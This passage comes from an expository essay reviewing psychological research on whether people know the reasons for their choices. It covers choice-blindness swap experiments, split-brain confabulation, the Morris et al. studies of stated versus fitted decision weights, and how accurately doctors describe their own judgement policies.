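All of these rates depend on people admitting that they noticed the swap. Moore and Haggard suggested that some participants might have suspected one but not wanted to tell the experimenter. It is awkward to tell a scientist that he has given you the wrong photograph, and perhaps more so to accuse him of cheating.

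The Lund researchers, who had tested nearly 500 people by 2006, reply that participants are often astonished when they learn about the trick, sometimes to the point of disbelief. It would also be strange for someone to notice a swap, hide it, and then insist that he would notice one if it happened. In the supermarket experiment, the researchers revealed the trick before asking shoppers a final time whether they had noticed anything. Hall and colleagues argue that social pressure at that point should encourage people to claim that they had.

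The supermarket study also tested whether people had registered the swap without being aware of it. Shoppers who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as those who had received their favourite, with average ratings of about 8 out of 10. Their ratings of how easy it was to tell the two samples apart didn't differ significantly either, though for tea the difference only just missed the usual threshold. These ratings make it less likely that many shoppers were secretly suspicious, but they are too crude to rule out a faint sense that something was off. Johansson and colleagues accept that an experiment that forced people to guess on every trial whether a swap had taken place would probably find more detection, but they wanted to know what people notice when they have no reason to be on guard.

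One result from the supermarket study suggests that politeness may have played a part. The researchers told half of the shoppers that they could keep the jam or tea they chose as a free gift, expecting them to pay closer attention. For tea, the detection rate was instead lower among shoppers promised a gift (19.6%) than among the others (46.3%), and for jam the promise made no difference. Hall and colleagues think it more likely that shoppers without a gift overstated what they had noticed, but they admit that people who expect a gift may be less willing to complain.

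The later paper *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* describes three experiments in which the experimenters acted competent or incompetent. Participants were more likely to report the mismatch when the experimenters seemed less competent. Perhaps they felt freer to correct them, in which case some participants in other experiments may have noticed the mismatch but politely said nothing. But they may also have checked more carefully what an incompetent experimenter gave them. In a newer thesis from Lund, Vogel removed the deception by telling people to look out for false feedback about their choices, and they still missed some of it. Politeness can't explain those misses, since the participants' task was to point out false feedback. Politeness probably lowers detection rates somewhat without accounting for the whole effect.

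### What a missed swap proves

Even if people do miss most swaps, this shows only that they failed to notice or remember an outcome. A person can forget which of two photographs he pointed to and still know that he likes dark eyes. He also has good reason to trust that the picture in his hand is the one he chose, because outside psychology experiments people nearly always receive what they point at. Johansson and colleagues remark that someone who reaches for a beer very seldom ends up with a glass of milk.

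The philosophy blog post *refining our understanding of choice* (2015) connects the experiments to the older view that confabulation fills gaps in memory, as it did for Kopelman's patient who no longer remembered his brother's visits. On this view, people give false reasons for a swapped face only if they have lost or distorted their memory of what mattered in the choice. If this is right, we can't assume that people explain choices they remember well in the same way.

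The evidence on memory is mixed. McLaughlin and Somerville asked participants five questions about the task and found that those who remembered more were not significantly better at catching swaps. They admit the quiz was an imperfect measure, and it tested memory for the task in general rather than for the particular choice.

McLaughlin and Somerville classified 115 explanations from people who had not noticed that their chosen fund had been swapped for another, and independent raters checked the classification. Only 20% of the explanations contained details that fitted the new fund and not the original. For example, someone who had chosen a fund of American and European bonds praised the economic boom in Asia. Another 62% described the original fund. One participant said she had picked a biotechnology fund because it was based on European government bonds, which was true of the fund she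 had originally chosen. The remaining 18% of explanations were too vague or empty to classify.

So most of these people missed the swap but could still give reasons that matched their real choice, which shows that people can miss a swap without inventing reasons. The reasons they gave may still not be why they chose as they did, since a person can remember what a fund was like without knowing what drew her to it. The share of invented reasons may well be higher for faces, where the participant explains his choice while looking at the wrong face. In the pension study, most of the portfolio on the screen was correct. The raters were also cautious about calling anything a confabulation, so 20% is probably an underestimate.

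Most of the reasons people give for their everyday choices might be right rather than invented, even given the results of the face experiments. Suppose that a participant asked to explain his choice looks at the picture in his hand, finds something he likes about it, and gives that as his reason. This method produces a false account if the pictures were swapped, but often a true one if they weren't, because the taste that makes him praise a woman's eyes now may be what led him to choose her a few seconds ago. His explanations would sound the same in both cases, which is what the Lund researchers found.

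This would somewhat reassure people who want to trust ordinary explanations, but not those who believe in introspection. The participant would work out his reason from the picture and what he knows of his tastes, rather than remember how he decided. An observer who knew his tastes equally well could do the same. Nisbett and Wilson held a similar view of correct explanations in general, though they emphasised theories that most people share rather than knowledge of one's own likes. The swap experiments make this view more plausible but don't test it directly, because on ordinary trials the researchers have no independent record of why anyone chose a face.

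It is also unclear whether the participants meant to describe how they had decided. "She has such a round little nose" may be a justification for finding a woman attractive, offered while looking at her picture. "I liked her eyes" is more clearly a claim about the past. Johansson et al. found that people used both past and present tense, with no significant difference between swapped and ordinary trials. So some of the explanations were probably descriptions of how people had decided, and these were false if they cited a feature that only the rejected woman had. Others may have been justifications for finding the woman in the picture attractive.

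Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested whether people have more access to their decisions than the original experiments suggest. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, they repeated the face experiment, but for some of the choices, an expert interviewer helped participants carefully recall how they had chosen before showing them the swapped picture. With this help, participants caught 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues cite a rate of 79.6% undetected in the Lund experiments, so people without guidance caught about 20%. They conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right kind of effort.

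The 20% comes from other people in another laboratory, but a gap that large is unlikely to come only from differences between the two groups of participants. It is strong evidence that people can retain much more about a choice than they usually do, but weaker evidence that they can observe how they made it. Someone who spends several minutes describing a face and his reaction to it will remember the face better, and that alone could be enough for him to notice a swap. He might still be wrong about why he preferred the first woman. The experimenters knew which face he had chosen, but they could not check his account of what had attracted him to it.

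## What do split-brain patients show?

Neuroscientists have been able to check the reasons a small group of epilepsy patients gave for their choices against the real causes, which the experimenters in the face studies could not do. After brain surgery, these patients sometimes act on information that never reaches the part of the brain that controls speech, yet some of them confidently explain what they did.

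### The operation

The brain's left and right hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres. When nothing else controls a patient's epilepsy, surgeons can cut the bundle to keep seizures on one side of the brain. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that surgeons now rarely perform the operation, and only in a few parts of the world.

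Andrew Akelaitis studied patients after the operation in the 1940s and found no change in how they behaved or thought. But Roger Sperry's laboratory at Caltech found that in cats and monkeys with a severed callosum, information presented to one hemisphere stayed there. Sperry's student Michael Gazzaniga then tested a man known as W.J. before and after surgery. Gazzaniga recalls in his short autobiography, *Michael S. Gazzaniga*, that before surgery W.J. could name things on either side of his view and in either hand. After it, W.J. and the patients who followed him could still name a picture on the right. When a picture appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but they could point to a matching object.

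This happens because of how the eyes connect to the brain. When someone looks straight at a dot, information about whatever is to the left of the dot goes from both eyes to the right hemisphere, and information about whatever is to the right goes to the left hemisphere. Normally the callosum then passes the information across. In a split-brain patient, a picture flashed on the left too briefly for the eyes to turn towards it reaches only the right hemisphere. The left hemisphere controls speech in most people, so the patient can't name the picture. But the right hemisphere controls the fingers of the left hand, so he can point. Touch works in a similar way. The psychologist Michael Miller told Fernandez that a patient with a comb in his left hand can't say what it is, but will run it through his hair when asked to use it.

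### The shovel and the chicken shed

In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and his student Joseph LeDoux drove a mobile laboratory to New Hampshire every month to test a new group of patients, including one known as P.S. They wanted to know what a patient would say about an action his left hand took in response to a picture he couldn't name.

In the best-known trial, a picture of a chicken's claw flashed on the right and reached P.S.'s left hemisphere, while a snow scene flashed on the left and reached his right hemisphere. He was asked to point to the cards that went best with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, both correct. When the researchers asked him why, he could see where his hands were pointing, but his left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had information about the claw and not the snow scene. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes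 the start of his answer: "Oh, that's simple." He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *Creative brains* points out that he could have said "I don't know".

The researchers knew why P.S.'s left hand had chosen the shovel because they had shown him the snow scene themselves, so they could compare the reason he gave for that choice with its actual cause. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do this for individual shoppers because they couldn't tell which shoppers had been influenced by an item's position, and in the choice-blindness experiments people were explaining choices they hadn't made.

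A single trial would not establish why the left hand chose the shovel, since a hand pointing at random to one of four cards would land on it a quarter of the time. The researchers could be confident because patients' left hands were reliable at this task. Gazzaniga writes in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) that both hemispheres "easily picked the correct card".

Like Bortolotti's Swati, P.S. may have meant his answer only to justify his choice. But he gave no sign of realising that he didn't know why he had chosen the shovel with his left hand. If he meant to explain how he had chosen it, he confabulated.

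Researchers have also flashed written words to the right hemisphere. This works only if that hemisphere can read, and the encyclopedia entry *Michael Gazzaniga* describes P.S. as the first split-brain patient known to have this ability. Gazzaniga has often described trials with the command "walk". A patient would get up to leave, and when Gazzaniga asked where he was going, the patient would say something like "to get a Coke". He had stood up because of the command, although by then he may really have wanted a Coke.

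Discover's *The last of the split brain patients* retells another of Gazzaniga's favourite examples. The word "smile" went to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to his left, and he drew a smiling face. When Gazzaniga asked why, he replied that nobody wants a sad face around. This is weaker evidence than the shovel example, since plenty of people draw a smile when asked for a face. He also drew with his right hand, whose fingers the left hemisphere controls, so it isn't clear how the word "smile" affected the drawing.

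### Does everyone have an interpreter?

Gazzaniga and LeDoux called whatever produces these explanations the "interpreter". Gazzaniga hypothesised that the left hemisphere contains a mechanism that is "constantly looking for order and reason, even when there is none", and that it often gets things wrong as a result. *The Left Brain's Interpreter*, Weber State University's summary of his book *Mind Matters*, extends this idea to everyone. On this view, much brain activity happens outside awareness, and the interpreter comes up with theories about the resulting behaviour.

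According to the hypothesis, the left hemispheres of split-brain patients invent causes for acts that began in the right. P.S.'s answer is direct evidence for this. The hypothesis also includes the broader claim that a similar mechanism produces the explanations people with intact brains give for their own behaviour.

P.S.'s case is much weaker evidence for the claim about everyone, because his operation kept the snow scene from reaching the hemisphere that controlled his speech. If his callosum had been intact, the scene would have reached that hemisphere, and he would probably have said that he chose the shovel because of the snow. W.J. could name pictures on either side before his operation. The general claim holds only if people with intact brains also do things for reasons that never reach the speech system, and make up explanations in much the same way.

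Gazzaniga's article offers some evidence from healthy people. In a test by George Wolford, people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so anyone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. People instead try to work out the sequence, and are right only 68% of the time. That is the score to expect from someone who guesses "top" on 80% of trials, without being able to tell which ones:

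$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

When split-brain patients guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen, the right hemisphere settles on guessing "top" every time, while the left keeps looking for a pattern. When asked to explain why they are trying to work out the sequence, patients always have a theory. The test suggests that healthy people share the left hemisphere's habit of looking for patterns that aren't there. However, it involves mistakes about a light, which are different from mistakes about one's own reasons.

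Gazzaniga also cites memory research showing that in split-brain patients, the left hemisphere produces many false memories and the right does not. Using brain scans, Miller found that areas at the front of the left hemisphere were active when healthy people recalled things that hadn't happened. This research is quite indirect evidence about how people explain their decisions. The updated article in Scientific American (2002) leaves out the scans. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* notes that the interpreter's proposed location fits studies of self-consciousness in healthy people. But one brain region can be involved in many tasks, so an overlap doesn't show that the same mechanism is at work.

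The best support comes from experiments like Nisbett and Wilson's, in which healthy people often made the same mistakes about their reasons as outsiders did. The side of P.S.'s brain that controlled speech was in much the same position as those outsiders. Someone who had seen only the claw and then watched a hand point to a shovel might well have given the chicken shed as the reason too. So ordinary guesswork about causes could explain both P.S.'s answer and those of the healthy people, without a special mechanism in the left hemisphere.

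### How much can so few patients show?

According to Discover, most of this research comes from about a dozen patients. Surgeons cut only the callosum in some and other connections as well in others. Gazzaniga warns in Scientific American that generalising from one person to another can be dangerous. The right hemispheres of his first three patients could process some language, but he later concluded that most people's can't handle even the most basic language. Another patient, J.W., became able to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery. The written-command trials therefore depend on patients who are unusual even among split-brain patients.

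All of the patients also had severe epilepsy, often for years, which may have changed how their brains were organised before surgery. W.J.'s normal performance before his operation shows that information could pass between his hemispheres, but not that his brain was otherwise typical.

Most of the evidence about patients' explanations consists of a few memorable answers. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) asked a patient known as TJ to copy patterns with coloured blocks. She couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square with her right hand, and after a while she said there was something wrong with her vision. She then got five of six patterns right with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues suggest that TJ's left hemisphere was making up an excuse, but they call the observation anecdotal. She tried only two patterns with her right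 hand, and blaming her eyes was a reasonable guess for someone suddenly failing at an easy task.

Patients don't always invent an answer. When a picture appears on the left, they typically say they saw nothing, and when the researchers put an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted she felt nothing. Sometimes patients admit that they don't know why their left hand did something. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after the word "Texas" reached his right hemisphere. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it, but that isn't the same as giving a false reason. Gazzaniga's 1998 article doesn't say how often patients invented a reason or admitted ignorance, so it is hard to know how typical P.S. was.

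### How divided are split-brain patients?

Since 2017, researchers have also disagreed about how completely the operation divides a patient. Yair Pinto and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested two patients. *Split brain* (2017) confirms that the patients couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides of their view, but they could tell that something had appeared on either side and respond with either hand or by speaking. Pinto's team concluded that the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness was not. The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) says this conclusion "directly contradicts current orthodoxy". *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) again argues that conscious processes remain unified.

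The 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues, whose authors include researchers from both sides of the debate, concludes that the evidence can't settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. It suggests that earlier patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant they couldn't identify or name what they saw. Information might cross through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact, or each hemisphere might have some control over both arms. Patients may also learn to cue themselves, for example with tiny movements of the eyes or face that carry information from one hemisphere to the other.

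Bekir and colleagues found much clearer signs of division in three patients with a completely severed callosum. When they touched a finger on one of TJ's hands, she could indicate the spot with the same hand all 26 times. When she had to indicate the matching spot on her other hand, she succeeded in only 4 of 30 attempts, no better than chance. A fourth patient, BT, still had about a centimetre of callosum at the back, and he passed every test, including all ten touches from one hand to the other. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues reported similar results from brain scans. They found widespread coordination between the hemispheres with only a centimetre of callosum intact, and severe disruption after a complete cut.

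The deeper connections were intact in all four patients, so they don't seem to be enough on their own to unite the hemispheres. Leftover callosum can't easily explain Pinto's results, though, because scans had confirmed that the callosum was completely cut in both of his patients. Bekir and colleagues think those patients may have been cueing themselves. The Bekir team's own evidence is limited too, since the researchers often had time for only a few trials, and one of their three fully divided patients copied the block patterns perfectly with both hands.

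The dispute makes little difference to whether P.S. gave a faithful account. Even if he was a single conscious person who had seen the snow but couldn't put it into words, he didn't choose the shovel because of the chicken shed. The dispute matters more for the claim about people in general. If Pinto is right, P.S. was one person who couldn't report what had influenced him, rather than a talking hemisphere guessing about a silent one. That would make him more like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

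## How often do people know how they decided?

Researchers ran most of the experiments so far to find situations in which people give false reasons, so the results are a poor guide to how often people get their reasons right. The strongest evidence that people often do comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), in which people chose between homes or films, without swaps or hidden hints. Of the 1,144 people in its five studies, 723 made choices and described how they had made them, and the other 421 watched someone else's choices and tried to describe how those were made.

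### Comparing fitted and stated weights

Each decider made 100 choices between two options, shown in a table with nine attributes. The homes varied in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and the films in plot, dialogue, cinematography and the like. The homes were imaginary, but the films were real, and people had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told deciders at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would have to describe it.

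Afterwards, the deciders reported how much each attribute had counted and what rule they had used. The researchers estimated fitted weights from the 100 choices and compared them with these stated weights. Here is a small example with four attributes:

| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet street | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stated weight | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

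This decider understates how much size mattered to her and overstates the kitchen and the street, but she has the order right. If $f$ stands for the fitted weights, $s$ for the stated ones, and a bar for an average, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (f_i-\bar f)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (f_i-\bar f)^2\,\sum (s_i-\bar s)^2}} = \frac{0.255}{\sqrt{0.3875 \times 0.21}} \approx 0.89.$$

The mean error is the average gap between the two rows, which is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.125. A higher correlation does not always mean a smaller error. If she had stated exactly half of every fitted weight, the correlation would be 1, but the mean error would rise to about 0.16.

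The correlation averaged 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second, which gave each person a different set of choices, and 0.57 for films. The mean errors were 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21, on a scale where weights run from −1 to 1. These errors are less impressive than the correlations, because even a completely wrong report can have a small mean error. If someone chose purely by size but said she had chosen purely by kitchen, her mean error over nine attributes would be only 2/9, or 0.22, while her correlation would be slightly below zero.

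About half of the people in the studies of homes, and 15% in the study of films, chose by a single attribute, so their task was easy because they only had to remember which one. Excluding these people lowers the average correlations a little, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues also left out about a fifth of the deciders they recruited, including people who rushed the instructions, failed comprehension questions or gave incoherent answers. That makes sense for finding out what attentive people know, but it probably overstates somewhat how well people in general know how they decided.

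A high correlation can also hide a serious omission. Suppose a doctor considers nine factors, and her fitted weights are 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and five zeros. She reports eight of them exactly, but says the patient's age, which has a weight of 0.3, didn't count at all. The correlation between her reported and fitted weights is still about 0.96.

### Knowing the rule

Two people can give attributes the same weights and still make different choices if they use the weights differently. The textbook method is to multiply each attribute by its weight and add up the results. Morris and colleagues also looked for three shortcuts. A person can decide based on one attribute alone, treat every attribute she cares about as equally important, or note which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Some of these can be combined, which gives six possible rules in all.

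Suppose the woman in the example compares a medium-sized home with an excellent kitchen on a quiet street and a larger home with a poor kitchen on a noisy one. The first home scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 each for kitchen and street. The second scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 each for kitchen and street. With her fitted weights, the first home totals 0.85 and the second 0.74, so she would choose the first, but she would choose the second if she went by size alone.

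People were less accurate about their rule than about their weights. In the two studies of homes, 35% and 36% of people identified their whole rule correctly, as did 47% in the study of films. Guessing would give about 17%. Some of the apparent errors may have arisen because the researchers' procedure misidentified the rule a person used. When they tested the procedure on simulated deciders whose rules they knew, it sometimes picked the wrong shortcuts, though it was right more than 80% of the time.

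### Why older studies found less accuracy

Since the 1960s, psychologists had compared the weights fitted to people's decisions with the weights people said they used, and had usually found a poor match. According to Morris and colleagues, studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used the textbook method, but only 40% of people in Morris and colleagues' own data did.

This assumption can make a faithful account look wrong. Suppose a house buyer gives size, kitchen and street equal weight. A model that allows the weights to differ will usually estimate three slightly different weights by chance, so her report that all three counted equally will look slightly wrong. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, describe another case, a buyer who wants a house that is neither too small nor too large. If the researcher's model assumes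 that bigger is always better or always worse, it may give size a weight near zero, because she rejects houses at both ends. The researcher would then mark her wrong for saying that size mattered a lot.

Some people may not use weights at all. Newell and Shanks suggest that they might judge a new case by its similarity to one they remember. Someone who picks the home most like her last one could explain that in a sentence but would struggle to state on a form how much the kitchen counted. Newell and Shanks also mention evidence that students are much better at recognizing their own weights among other people's than at producing the numbers themselves.

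It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from fitting each person's own rule. Morris and colleagues say that other ways of calculating the weights gave similar results, and their participants had also read an instruction to watch how they were choosing. The number of choices may have played a part too. Cash and Oppenheimer, whose own method needs only about a dozen choices, object that studies with more than 100 tire people and push them towards relying on one attribute. But the people choosing films also made 100 choices, and few of them relied on a single attribute, so the length of the task can't be the only reason half of the people choosing homes relied on one.

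### Deciders and observers

A decider might report her weights accurately by looking back over her choices and working out what they had in common. To test for this, Morris and colleagues gave observers much more information than Nisbett and Wilson had given theirs. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one decider, clicked on whatever the decider had picked, and then answered the same questions about the decider's weights and rule. Observers, unlike deciders, earned more money for more accurate answers.

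Deciders still did better than observers. Their correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders were also 24 to 35% more likely to identify the whole rule. So observers could work out a good deal from the choices, especially for homes, but deciders knew more about how they had chosen.

That extra knowledge may come from introspection, or from private facts of the kind that Nisbett and Wilson readily accepted. A woman who has known for years that she can't stand small rooms could report a large weight on size without remembering any of her 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think private facts are unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the decider. The second point is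 weak, since two women of the same age and race can feel very differently about kitchens. The researchers accept that they haven't ruled out this explanation, and suggest changing people's weights with a subtle visual cue whose effect would be hard to guess, then testing whether people can report the change.

Where the knowledge comes from matters less to someone who just wants a faithful account. In these studies, the person who made the choices was a better source than an observer who had watched every choice and had a financial incentive to answer correctly.

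But the accuracy of individual people's reports ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including attention, reasoning ability and how much insight people think they have into themselves. So people who believe they understand themselves well may be no better than others at reporting how they chose. Some of the variation is probably noise, since each person's correlation was calculated from only nine attributes.

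Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, and nobody guessed higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. However, the scientists were right in predicting that 36% of people would identify the rule.

### What the studies left out

The table helped the deciders a great deal by listing every attribute the researchers would later ask about, so nobody had to notice unaided that traffic might matter. Morris and colleagues say that influences may be harder to report when a choice presents them less explicitly, as most real choices do. The deciders also had little reason to hide their motives, since choosing a home for its kitchen isn't embarrassing. A landlord who picks tenants by their surnames has a reason to hide it, perhaps even from himself.

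The results also don't contradict the stockings study. The researchers randomised which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 80% of the time. Their models had a weight for each of the nine attributes but none for position, so a participant who unknowingly leaned slightly towards the home on the right could still get a perfect score. The studies show that people can know a lot about how they weighed the listed factors, but they can't show whether people would notice an unlisted influence.

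### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon's theory in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) would explain why people do well with a list in front of them. According to the theory, people can report what they paid attention to as long as it is still in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head is aware of steps along the way, such as 7 times 45 is 315, and can say them as she goes. If she adds 3 and 4, the answer comes straight from long-term memory, and there are no steps to report.

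Ericsson and Simon trust thinking aloud, where people say whatever is on their minds while they work, because someone who explains herself later has lost most of what was in short-term memory. She has to search long-term memory, where she may find something similar from another occasion, or she may fill the gap by inference. People can't answer some questions from memory at all. Nisbett and Wilson's students, for example, had never read the drowning scene without the messy crib, so they could only guess how that version would have affected them.

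Several experiments support the theory. In one from 1962, people sorted cards into two piles and said what rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct placements, people put about 72% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule only 48% of the time, which seemed to show that they were acting on knowledge they couldn't express. But with two piles, half of all guesses are right. Someone who knows the answer 43.6% of the time and guesses otherwise will score

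$$0.436 + \frac{0.564}{2} = 0.718.$$

Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell made this correction when they repeated the experiment. They also found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But saying a rule out loud may commit a person to following it, so this result is weaker evidence about rules that people keep to themselves.

In another experiment, people solved block puzzles while thinking aloud. Some felt that the solution had come to them suddenly, but their recorded comments showed the steps leading to it. Ericsson and Simon see a similar pattern in Maier's experiment with the two cords. The people who forgot the hint, a swinging cord, were those who described the solution as arriving all at once, while everyone who described more than one step mentioned it.

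Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that thinking aloud has limits. People fall silent when a task gets hard, and practice makes steps automatic, so a novice may report things that an expert can't. Asking for reasons during a task can also change how people do it. In one study, teenagers who had to say how figures were alike or different did better on a reasoning test, but took longer. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is reliable "only for what it positively contains". If the doctor in the bypass example thought aloud, she might read out the patient's age and move on to the kidneys without saying that the age had made the operation seem more dangerous.

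### How to show that someone is unaware

When people fail to mention an influence, they may be unaware of it, or the researcher may have asked badly. Newell and Shanks set four requirements for telling these apart. The first, reliability, is that answers shouldn't depend on things that had no effect on the choice. For example, a wish to please the experimenter may have led some students to blame a power saw for their film ratings.

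The question must also be relevant to what drove the choice. Newell and Shanks imagine someone who orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy, but has forgotten that her mother told her so years ago. She still knows why she ordered it. Their other requirements are immediacy (asking during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards) and sensitivity (giving people the best chance to remember, for example by showing them the same information again).

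They apply these requirements to a 2003 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, in which people learned to predict job candidates' suitability from their scores on several tests. Evans and colleagues concluded that people had learned largely without awareness, because their ratings of how relevant each test was didn't track their performance. But people gave these ratings only after judging 40 more candidates without feedback. They also did three such tasks in a session, all with tests labelled by the same letters, so they could easily have confused the tests from one task with those from another. In 2006, David Lagnado and colleagues avoided this problem in a similar task by asking people after each prediction how much they had relied on each piece of information. These ratings correlated strongly with the fitted weights, and in a further experiment, asking for them didn't affect how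 well people did.

Newell and Shanks review research on decisions and find little convincing evidence of unconscious influences. In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues agree that nobody has established the existence of an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences at all. They are right to be cautious, because a badly designed test of awareness can't show whether people were aware.

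The four requirements also describe much better conditions than people usually face. A patient's family may ask the doctor for her reasons a week later, when she no longer has the file in front of her and may be worried about a complaint. If she gets them wrong, Newell and Shanks could fairly defend her introspection by saying that she once knew her reasons and the family asked too late, but the family would still have a false account.

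### When an account is likely to be right

Nobody can give a single figure for how often people know how they decided, because everyday decisions depend on both obvious factors and influences people don't suspect, in unknown proportions.

The evidence is more useful for judging particular accounts than for estimating how often people know how they decided. People tend to be right about their reasons when they deliberately compared a few factors that they could see, when someone asks soon afterwards about that specific decision, and when they have nothing to hide. They tend to be wrong about influences they never attended to or wouldn't think of as reasons, such as the order of the options. They also tend to be wrong about what they would have done in other circumstances.

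If the doctor says, just after closing the file, that the patient's kidneys worried her more than the long recovery, she is probably right. We have much less reason to believe her if she adds that it made no difference that the patient had just turned eighty.

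## Do experts know how they judge?

The fair comparison for an AI system that advises on bypass surgery is with doctors, judges and other professionals, not with the people who reported their weights so well in 2025, who were choosing homes. Professionals have trained for years and decide similar cases every week. That experience might help them know how they decide, but it might also make that harder, if practice turns deliberate steps into habits they no longer notice.

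The main studies of doctors' accounts of how they judge are old, dating from 1983 to 2000. Like other studies of that period, they generally assume that everyone uses the textbook method, so they may make professionals look somewhat worse than they are.

### What family doctors said they used

In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) asked 33 British family doctors how likely they would be to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to imaginary patients. Each description covered 13 factors, such as cholesterol level, smoking and family history. Afterwards the doctors looked at a list of the factors and rated how much each had counted. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, by Evans, Harries and colleagues, describes the same kind of task, with 130 patients per doctor.

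The correlation between stated and fitted weights averaged 0.66. It was 0.69 when 34 doctors did a similar task about drugs to prevent migraine, and 0.67 when 12 did one about hormone replacement therapy. These correlations fall between those for people choosing films (0.57) and people choosing homes (0.80 or more). They don't suggest that medical training gives people unusual insight into their own decisions, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

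The doctors' errors mostly ran in one direction. This table covers six of the 13 factors in the cholesterol task:

| Factor | Doctors who said it counted (of 33) | Doctors whose decisions it measurably affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 33 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 30 | 22 |
| Smoking | 29 | 14 |
| High blood pressure | 31 | 8 |
| Family history of heart disease | 30 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 27 | 6 |

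Nearly all the doctors were right that they used cholesterol, but about four times as many said they used blood pressure or family history as measurably did. Some of them may have been right, because by a rough calculation the study would usually have missed a weight as small as 0.1, about a quarter of the average weight on cholesterol. But the doctors often said that these factors had counted a lot. On a scale up to 10, the average doctor rated two or three more factors above 5 than had any measurable effect.

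In the migraine task, doctors also underestimated how much one factor dominated. They gave the frequency of a patient's attacks an average rating of 9.2 and their length 6.8, but the average fitted weights were 0.67 and 0.10.

When doctors gave a factor a low rating, it usually did have little effect. High ratings were much less informative, since some highly rated factors had a strong effect and others had almost none. So a doctor who says that a patient's occupation hardly mattered is probably right. This gives us no more reason to believe what she says about the eightieth birthday, because the doctors were rating a list of ordinary clinical and personal facts, and a model with a single linear weight for age would probably miss a sudden drop at 80 anyway.

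Perhaps so many doctors claim to use blood pressure because they look at it. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports an experiment in which 30 family doctors had to choose which facts about a patient to reveal on a screen. Their ratings of importance resembled the pattern of what they looked at, but not the pattern of what influenced them. This fits Ericsson and Simon's theory that people can report what they paid attention to. A doctor who checks every patient's blood pressure will remember checking it, and may conclude that it mattered even if the reading almost never changed her decision.

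Doctors may also be reporting what they think ought to matter. In the cholesterol task, Harries predicted each doctor's decisions twice, once from the doctor's stated weights and once from the fitted weights. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the predictions from stated weights agreed across doctors at 0.62, and those from fitted weights at only 0.46. The doctors differed less in how they described their practice than in how they made decisions. We would expect this if they drew partly on a shared idea of good medicine, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants seemed to draw on shared theories about causes. In the migraine task, though, the two figures were almost the same.

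### Specialists who did no better than equal weights

The results for rheumatologists, who treat diseases of the joints, are worse. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1986), in *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis*, asked 89 British and Australian specialists to judge the severity of the disease in "paper patients" (written case descriptions) and to say how important various clinical and laboratory measures were. The weights the specialists said they gave these measures explained 39% of the variation in their own judgements.

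Harries's review of this research compares the weights specialists said they used with two alternatives. Weights fitted to their judgements, which covered 50 cases and ten measures, explained 73% of the variation. This comparison favours the fitted weights because they were derived from the same judgements they are used to explain, and the usual statistical correction lowers the figure to about 66%. A formula that gave all ten measures equal weight, and so was not fitted to the judgements, explained 41%. For 49 of the 89 specialists, it did better than their stated weights.

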